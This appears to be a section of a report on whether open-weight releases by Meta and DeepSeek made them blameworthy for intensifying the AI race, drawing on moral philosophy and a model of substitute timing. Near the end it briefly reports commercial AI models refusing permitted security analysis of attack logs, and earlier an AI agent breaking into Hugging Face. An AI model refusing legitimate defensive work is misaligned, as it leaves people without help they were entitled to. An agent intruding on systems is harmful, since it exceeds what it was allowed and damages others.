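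R1 helped change officials' goals in the AI race. Export controls are based on the assumption that the United States has something China needs, whereas the newer worry is that Americans will depend on Chinese models. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that the country needs "leading open models founded on American values" and that such models have geostrategic value. Zuckerberg had made a similar case in 2024, when Meta's models led the field. After R1 and the growth of Qwen, the government could no longer assume that the most popular open models would be American. The plan's passage on open models names no company, so R1's influence on it is a plausible inference.

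At a House hearing, Evans said that China was dominating the open-source AI race and asked how it had got ahead. Mr. Chilson, a witness, replied that Chinese companies had turned to open models partly because they could not match America's closed ones, according to the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Legislative Hearing on American Economic Competitiveness*.

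### Support for safety rules

The American government's turn against AI regulation began before R1, so R1 did not cause it. The Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. California's governor had also vetoed a strict AI safety bill four months before the release.

Competition with China remained an argument against regulation afterwards, and it made some rules harder to pass without ending support for them. In June 2026, Representative Erin Houchin supported a draft law that would override some state rules, warning against regulating "ourselves into falling behind China", as quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. But the same draft would require large developers to report critical safety incidents. California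 had passed a law on safety plans and incident reports in September 2025, eight months after R1.

Open models had their clearest effect on a safety measure in August 2026. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary programme under which developers would submit their most advanced models to the government before release. On 4 August, officials told American companies that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, says the exemption covers American open-weight models. The two accounts are consistent if the programme covers only closed American models with the strongest cyber capabilities, as Xinhua's sources said.

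The exemption puts closed developers at a disadvantage, because their models may face a delay that open competitors avoid. It also has a practical justification, because a Chinese company has little reason to submit a model to the US government voluntarily. American agencies can also download and test open weights once they are public, although by then it is too late to prevent the release.

The incidents that most increased support for safety rules involved closed models. The White House sped up its testing programme after Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its Mythos model was good at finding computer vulnerabilities. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a dangerous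 system.

The act probably would not cover most models like R1. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1's training cost and yearly income were both well below those thresholds. Even if the act did cover such a model, an order could not shut down copies that people had already downloaded.

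## Whether the releasers are to blame

A company can cause harm without being at fault, just as a careful driver can hit a child who runs into the road. Blaming Meta or DeepSeek for intensifying the AI race therefore requires showing both that their releases had that effect and that the companies acted worse than they should have.

According to the political philosopher Dennis Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017), a person is responsible for an outcome only if their act or omission was one of its causes and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. They are to blame only if they also lacked a good enough justification.

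Thompson adds that the outcome needs a precise description. People who ask who caused the environmental harm from an oil spill may find nobody in particular, but they may find several people if they ask who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. "A more intense race" is a vague outcome, like environmental harm. There is good evidence that DeepSeek helped Moonshot build a larger model, but no such evidence that it made OpenAI test its models less. Blaming DeepSeek for reduced testing would therefore be premature even if all the other conditions held.

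### Many contributors

Thompson describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The problem is milder than usual inside Meta and DeepSeek, because Zuckerberg and Liang each publicly defended openness as their own policy. It is more serious across the industry, where dozens of developers, investors and officials affected the race, most of them only slightly.

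In a 1975 paper, the philosopher Jonathan Glover argued that small contributions still count. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), course notes on the paper, retells his example of a hundred bandits who rob a hundred villagers of their lunch. Each villager has a hundred baked beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit does a hundredth of the total harm, which amounts to one whole lunch.

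He applied this reasoning to harms that build up gradually, like pollution. Other harms have a sharp threshold, as when a single vote decides an election. A shrinking lead can involve both. Suppose the leading developer is twelve months ahead and needs six of those months for safety work. Five other developers release their weights one after another, and each release shortens the lead by two months. The leader still has just enough time after the third release, but not after the fourth. It would be strange to blame only the fourth developer, since it did the same thing as the first three and its release crossed the threshold only because of theirs.

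Harder cases arise when the harm would have happened anyway. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot the same man at the same moment. Neither made him worse off, because the other's bullet would have killed him anyway. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, observes that Parfit's argument rests mainly on intuitions about such cases.

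Parfit later changed his mind. In an unpublished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he argued that we need only consider each person's own act and what that person had reason to believe. If neither gunman knew about the other, each is to blame for attempted murder. If each was certain that the other would shoot, their blame depends on why they fired. The chapter *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's earlier view and argues that intentions decide whether such acts are wrong.

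On either of these later views, a developer can't escape blame just by pointing out that someone else released a similar model in the same week. If it expected to be the only one releasing such a model, it had reason to think its release would matter. But the gunmen meant to kill, and nothing suggests that Meta or DeepSeek wanted other developers to be less careful, so if the two companies were at fault, it was for carelessness.

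### "Someone else would have done it"

Glover's paper opens with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. He agrees it would be better if nobody did this work, but says someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Defenders of open releases can argue the same way, since Alibaba or another company would soon have published a model like R1.

Thompson objects that if this excuse clears the first person, it also clears whoever would have taken that person's place, and so on until nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if the result would have depended on it had no other act been enough to produce that result. By this standard, releasing R1 was a cause of the progress others made by building on it, even if another company would have supplied a substitute.

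The excuse is partly true, however. A release that comes a week before a substitute has less effect than one that comes two years before. It is therefore more useful to ask how much time the release saved other developers.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a simple way to think about this. In his model, someone without access to a powerful AI model waits a random time for an adequate substitute. The chance of getting one in the next short interval is always the same, and a rate λ describes how high it is per year. The average wait is 1/λ years, so immediate release brings access forward by that much on average. The chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), which gives these figures:

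| λ per year | Average wait | Still without a substitute after six months | Still without one after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 61% | 37% |
| 2 | 6 months | 37% | 14% |
| 4 | 3 months | 14% | 2% |

If a developer has several independent ways to get a substitute, their rates add up. Suppose a developer waiting for something like R1 could expect another open release at a rate of 1 a year, success through distillation at 0.6, and success through its own research at 0.4. The total is 2 a year, so it would wait six months on average. If closed developers stopped distillation completely, the rate would fall to 1.4 and the average wait would rise to almost nine months.

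Commey designed the model to compare attackers and defenders who might use a dangerous AI, not companies in a race. His rates are illustrative, and he warns that nobody has measured the real ones. With the rates in his main example, sophisticated attackers wait an average of about thirteen months and defenders about seventeen.

The model also helps estimate who gains from a release. A user's expected gain at time t is qe^(−λt), where q is how useful the released model is to that user. A weak developer usually has a longer wait for a substitute, but it doesn't always gain more, because the gain also depends on usefulness. In one of Commey's examples, a user with a λ of 2 and a usefulness of 5 gains 0.68 after a year, while a user with a λ of 0.5 and a usefulness of 1 gains 0.61. If the first user is a company like Moonshot and the second is a university, the release does slightly more for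 the company, although the company would have found a substitute much sooner.

Measuring a release's effect in time also answers part of Thompson's worry. Suppose A releases its weights in January, B would have released similar weights in July, and C would have done so the following January. A's release saved other developers six months of waiting. If B still publishes its weights in July, it saves them no further time. But if neither A nor B had released anything, other developers would have waited a full year. A did make a difference, though it can fairly say that it was responsible for only six of the twelve months.

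This calculation assumes that B's plans did not depend on A's. Glover described what he called spirals, in which one act changes what others do. For example, a political party that loses a few votes looks weaker and then loses more. Open releases could work like this in reverse, since R1's success probably encouraged other Chinese companies to publish their weights. If so, R1 partly caused some of the later releases that seem to make it replaceable, so those releases can't excuse it.

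### The substitutes that existed

Other open models were available when Meta released LLaMA. Meta had published OPT in May 2022, and BigScience, an international group of researchers, had published BLOOM that summer. Touvron and colleagues judged both well below the best closed models. Either model was a substitute for a researcher who wanted to study any large model, but not for one who wanted a model of LLaMA's quality.

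Falcon was a better substitute. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, released the version with 40 billion weights in May 2023 and permitted commercial use. In Meta's later comparison, it scored lower than the largest LLaMA on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. LLaMA therefore gave developers who could make do with Falcon a usable model about three months sooner, and the gain was larger for those who needed LLaMA's full quality.

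Llama 2 also mattered less because of Falcon, a fairly good open model that companies could legally build products on two months earlier. But Llama 2 was clearly better, so it still gave developers something new.

For R1, the possible substitutes were closer in time. Alibaba had released the weights of its QwQ preview in November 2024 without fully explaining how it had trained the model, and QwQ was weaker than R1. Moonshot presented Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, in January 2025. It published a paper on how it had trained the model with reinforcement learning and claimed results close to o1's, but it kept the weights private. DeepSeek's contribution was to publish both the weights and the training method of a very strong model.

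R1's method was therefore highly replaceable, at least in outline. Its weights were harder to replace, but by July 2025 at the latest Alibaba had an open model that clearly outscored R1 on Epoch's index. This suggests that R1's release gave other developers weights of that quality at most about six months earlier than they would otherwise have had them. The lead could be longer if Alibaba learned something important from R1, or shorter because many developers could have used a somewhat weaker model or distilled a closed one.

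### Other people's choices

If OpenAI's executives shortened the company's safety tests, they made that decision themselves, since neither Meta nor DeepSeek could make it for them. Many people feel that a free choice of this kind breaks the link between the release and the final harm.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a version of this idea in English and American law. Bazargan-Forward (2016) quotes them in *Accountability and Intervening Agency* as saying that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. This applies only if the second person intends the harm or recklessly risks it, and is not acting together with the first.

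Moral responsibility does not have to follow this rule. Bazargan-Forward gives the example of a construction worker who carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight. A vandal takes it for a ride and damages property. The vandal is at fault, but so is the worker, who could have known that this might happen. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman similarly argues that two people can each be fully responsible for the same harm. He denies that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices for everyone as more people share it.

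Bazargan-Forward argues that the second person nonetheless acts worse. The vandal wrongs the owners of the damaged property and also wrongs the worker, by turning his mistake into a contribution to a crime he never wanted. If the vandal escapes, the owners can demand compensation from the worker.

The first person also usually creates less risk than the second. Suppose an open release raises the chance that a rival skips a safety test by five percentage points, and skipping the test raises the chance of a serious accident by two points. The release then adds 0.1 points of risk through that rival, a twentieth of what the rival adds by skipping the test. But a release reaches many developers at once. If thirty of them reacted the same way, it would add about three points in total, more than any one of them would add.

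Bazargan-Forward discusses acts that are wrong because they risk helping someone else do wrong. A rival that responds to R1 by hiring more engineers or cutting its prices does nothing wrong, so DeepSeek can't be an accomplice to it. The charge makes sense only if the releaser had reason to expect a rival to do something wrong in response, such as dropping a test that people's safety depended on.

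### What the releasers had reason to expect

People should judge a decision by what its makers had reason to believe when they made it. Parfit illustrated this with ten miners trapped together by rising water, equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B. A rescuer who closes the gate for the right shaft saves all ten, but one who guesses wrong lets them all drown. Closing a third gate saves nine men whichever shaft they are in. The rescuer should close the third gate, although someone who knew where the men were could save one more. The tenth man's death does not show that this decision was wrong.

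Ignorance does not excuse people if it came from carelessness. Thompson says that an executive can be to blame for a subordinate's mistake without foreseeing the exact act, if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. By that standard, Meta did not need to predict that someone would post LLaMA on 4chan, only that one of the many recipients might share the files.

A more intense race was harder to foresee than a leak. Bostrom had published the argument that openness shortens leads, and Liang knew from the 2024 price war that competitors watched DeepSeek. Both Meta and DeepSeek could therefore have expected rivals to catch up sooner. They had less reason to expect the leaders to respond by taking more risks. The formal models differ on this, so a careful executive who had read all of them would still have been uncertain.

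But uncertainty does not make a risk acceptable. Parfit's rule was to multiply each possible good or bad effect by its probability and add up the results. For example, suppose an act has a 50% chance of saving twenty people and a 20% chance of killing five. The expected gain is ten lives and the expected loss is one, so the expected net gain is nine lives. By this reasoning, a small chance of a catastrophe could count heavily against a release. But it would be unfair to count only the bad possibilities. A developer could reasonably have believed that an open release had a small chance of preventing a catastrophe, for instance by helping outside researchers find a dangerous flaw in time.

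### Whether the benefits justified the risk

Companies are normally allowed to compete even when it hurts their rivals. OpenAI had no right to keep its lead, so neither Meta nor DeepSeek needed its consent to offer a free alternative. But they would need to justify the added danger to everyone else.

Both companies can point to benefits for outsiders, of which lower prices are the best documented. Meta also claimed that developers could run Llama 3.1 405B on their own machines for about half the cost of GPT-4o. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026), a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own. He thinks having many different models could make power less concentrated and keep AI from settling into a single way of thinking. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, values open weights as the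 only way for people to truly own the AI they use.

The clearest example of a safety benefit comes from July 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. It finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open model run on its own computers. Commey cautions that this was a single incident and that nobody has measured how often closed models obstruct such work. GLM-5.2 came from Zhipu, so the incident supports openness in general, not Meta's or DeepSeek's releases in particular.

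Commey also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions: keeping control of the model, giving chosen defenders early access, releasing weights with safeguards, and releasing them with minimal restrictions. Release with safeguards did best in 43.6% of the combinations, early access for defenders in 31.3%, and continued control in 18.3%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depended heavily on the range of assumptions. When Commey widened that range, continued control did best almost as often as release with safeguards. A reasonable developer could therefore have thought a release was justified without being certain.

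The companies could have provided some of the benefits while releasing less. Researchers could have studied R1's weights without a published training method, and customers could have had low prices through DeepSeek's own service without the weights being released. But a service can raise its prices, refuse requests or shut down, so users would have been less independent than if they could run the model themselves.

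The companies' self-interest is a reason to check their justifications carefully. Commey notes that a company may release too much when openness undermines a competitor's product and misuse harms strangers rather than the company. A closed developer can also restrict too much, because it earns money from controlling access whether or not this makes anyone safer.

### Accusations and defences

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI who chaired the first International AI Safety Report, discussed DeepSeek's rise in VinFuture's *‘AI godfather’ sounds the alarm on growing risks in the AI race*. He warned that people could misuse open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, and that safety gets overlooked in the race. The second warning applies to every developer in the race, including those that release nothing.

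Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, welcomed R1. He argued that its success showed open models overtaking closed ones, not China overtaking the United States. He also pointed out that DeepSeek had built on open work, including Meta's, and that everyone could now build on DeepSeek's. This is a good argument that openness spreads progress, but it does not answer Bengio's concern, because progress that spreads quickly also shortens the time a leader can spend on safety.

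Alexander answers that concern differently, estimating that closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones for years. If closed models were safe and open ones dangerous, people would have those six months to prepare, with help from the better closed models. His argument assumes that closed developers would notice the danger and use the time well, which critics of the race doubt.

Artzi accuses both sides of avoiding the hard questions out of self-interest. He also rejects the idea that safeguards are pointless because determined people can get around them. There is a difference, he writes, between "leaving the pistol on the table and locking it in the cabinet". By the same reasoning, delaying a rival is not pointless just because it will eventually catch up.

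### Judging each actor

The degree of blame matters more here than a simple yes or no. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin assess people who contribute to someone else's wrong by how bad that wrong is, how responsible they were for their own act, how much the act contributed, and whether they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. No evidence suggests that Meta or DeepSeek wanted anyone to neglect safety, so the last factor counts in their favour. The other factors vary by case.

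**The person who leaked LLaMA** acted freely and must have known that nobody could take the files back. If they were one of the researchers Meta had approved, they also broke the terms they had agreed to. They made the decision for everyone when people could still have tried to persuade Meta, though they could argue that the public deserved access. They deserve blame for the leak but bear little responsibility for the race, because Falcon followed within three months and Meta gave away a better model in July.

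Meta's gated release of LLaMA resembles the bulldozer case, except that Meta gave out access deliberately and for a good purpose. Whether Meta was negligent depends on what it did to assess the risk of a leak, which it has not made public. If it considered the risk and judged that a leak would do little harm, its decision was defensible, and later events mostly support it. If it never considered the risk, it was careless, even though the model turned out not to be very dangerous. Either way, Meta deserves less blame for the leak than the leaker does, and very little blame for the race.

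Meta released these models deliberately, so it can't claim that someone else spread the weights. Still, there is hardly any reason to blame it for a dangerous race over Llama 2, which was well behind GPT-4, partly replaceable by Falcon, and useful to a great many people. Llama 3.1 405B is harder to judge, since it came near the best closed models of its day and Zuckerberg accepted that China would get it. People who believe American leadership is necessary for safety have a serious complaint about that decision, but those who expect Chinese and American developers to be about equally careful do not.

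DeepSeek contributed the most to other developers' progress because it published a strong model and explained how it had made it. It did so deliberately, and Liang does not seem to have considered how a shorter lead could affect safety. That is a fault in someone who hopes to build AGI, whatever effect R1 had, but how serious it is depends on disputed facts. If leading developers dropped important tests because of R1, DeepSeek shares some responsibility for a foreseeable kind of harm. If R1 did not change what they did, DeepSeek was at most careless about a risk that did not materialise. OpenAI's accusation of distillation, if true, would mean that DeepSeek broke OpenAI's terms, but it would not make the decision to publish R1 any more or less dangerous.

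**Companies that chose to speed up** had the most control over their own safety work. If OpenAI shortened its tests in 2025 and the lost time mattered, it deserves more blame than DeepSeek or Meta. Competition would not excuse it. Thompson compares people who say they had no choice to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard in a storm or lose the ship. The captain is still making a choice, even though the storm forced it on him. A company under pressure can launch later, release a weaker version or ask rivals to agree on a minimum period of testing. It deserves less blame if every realistic alternative would have given the lead to a more reckless rival, but it would need evidence for that. A company that sped up only by working harder or buying more chips needs no excuse.

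**Government officials**, unlike any company, could set the same rules for every developer under their authority. An official who opposed a useful safety rule by pointing to China is responsible for that choice, even if R1 made the argument more persuasive. Whether the official deserves blame depends on whether the rule would have reduced the danger and whether it would have let China overtake the United States. Officials who responded to R1 by supporting American open models or restricting chip sales may have made the contest more hostile, but they did not give up any safety by doing so.

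### Duties after a release

Even if a developer did nothing wrong in releasing a model, it can have a duty to reduce harm afterwards, just as a careful driver who hits a child must still stop and call an ambulance. The developer often knows its model's weaknesses better than anyone else, which can help it do so.

A developer can't recall released weights, but it can publish warnings, pay for outside testing and help people defend themselves against misuse. It can also release its next model differently. Commey recommends that developers review their release policy before each new generation and whenever other weights appear, running costs fall sharply or users remove safeguards. They should identify who would gain from a release and estimate how soon those people could find a substitute.

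He also shows when a delay would help. Suppose chosen defenders receive a model early and need time to put protections in place. They succeed if they finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the rate at which they finish and the release comes after τ years:

chance of success = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders need two years on average and attackers find a substitute in three months, a one-year delay succeeds only 11% of the time, and an indefinite delay would hardly do better. If defenders need three months and attackers need a year, a six-month delay succeeds 73% of the time. Meta delayed the open version of Muse Spark by about six months, though as far as is known it did not do so to give defenders a head start.

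Thompson would assign such duties to particular people. He criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for avoiding judgments about individuals, because this left later officials with less guidance on what they should do. He wants organisations to appoint overseers who are independent, know the work well, and must answer for ignoring a known flaw. Independence and knowledge can conflict, because people often learn how an organisation really works by becoming close to its members. An AI company could give such an overseer the authority to delay a release. If the company then rushed out dangerous weights, outsiders would know whom to ask for an explanation.
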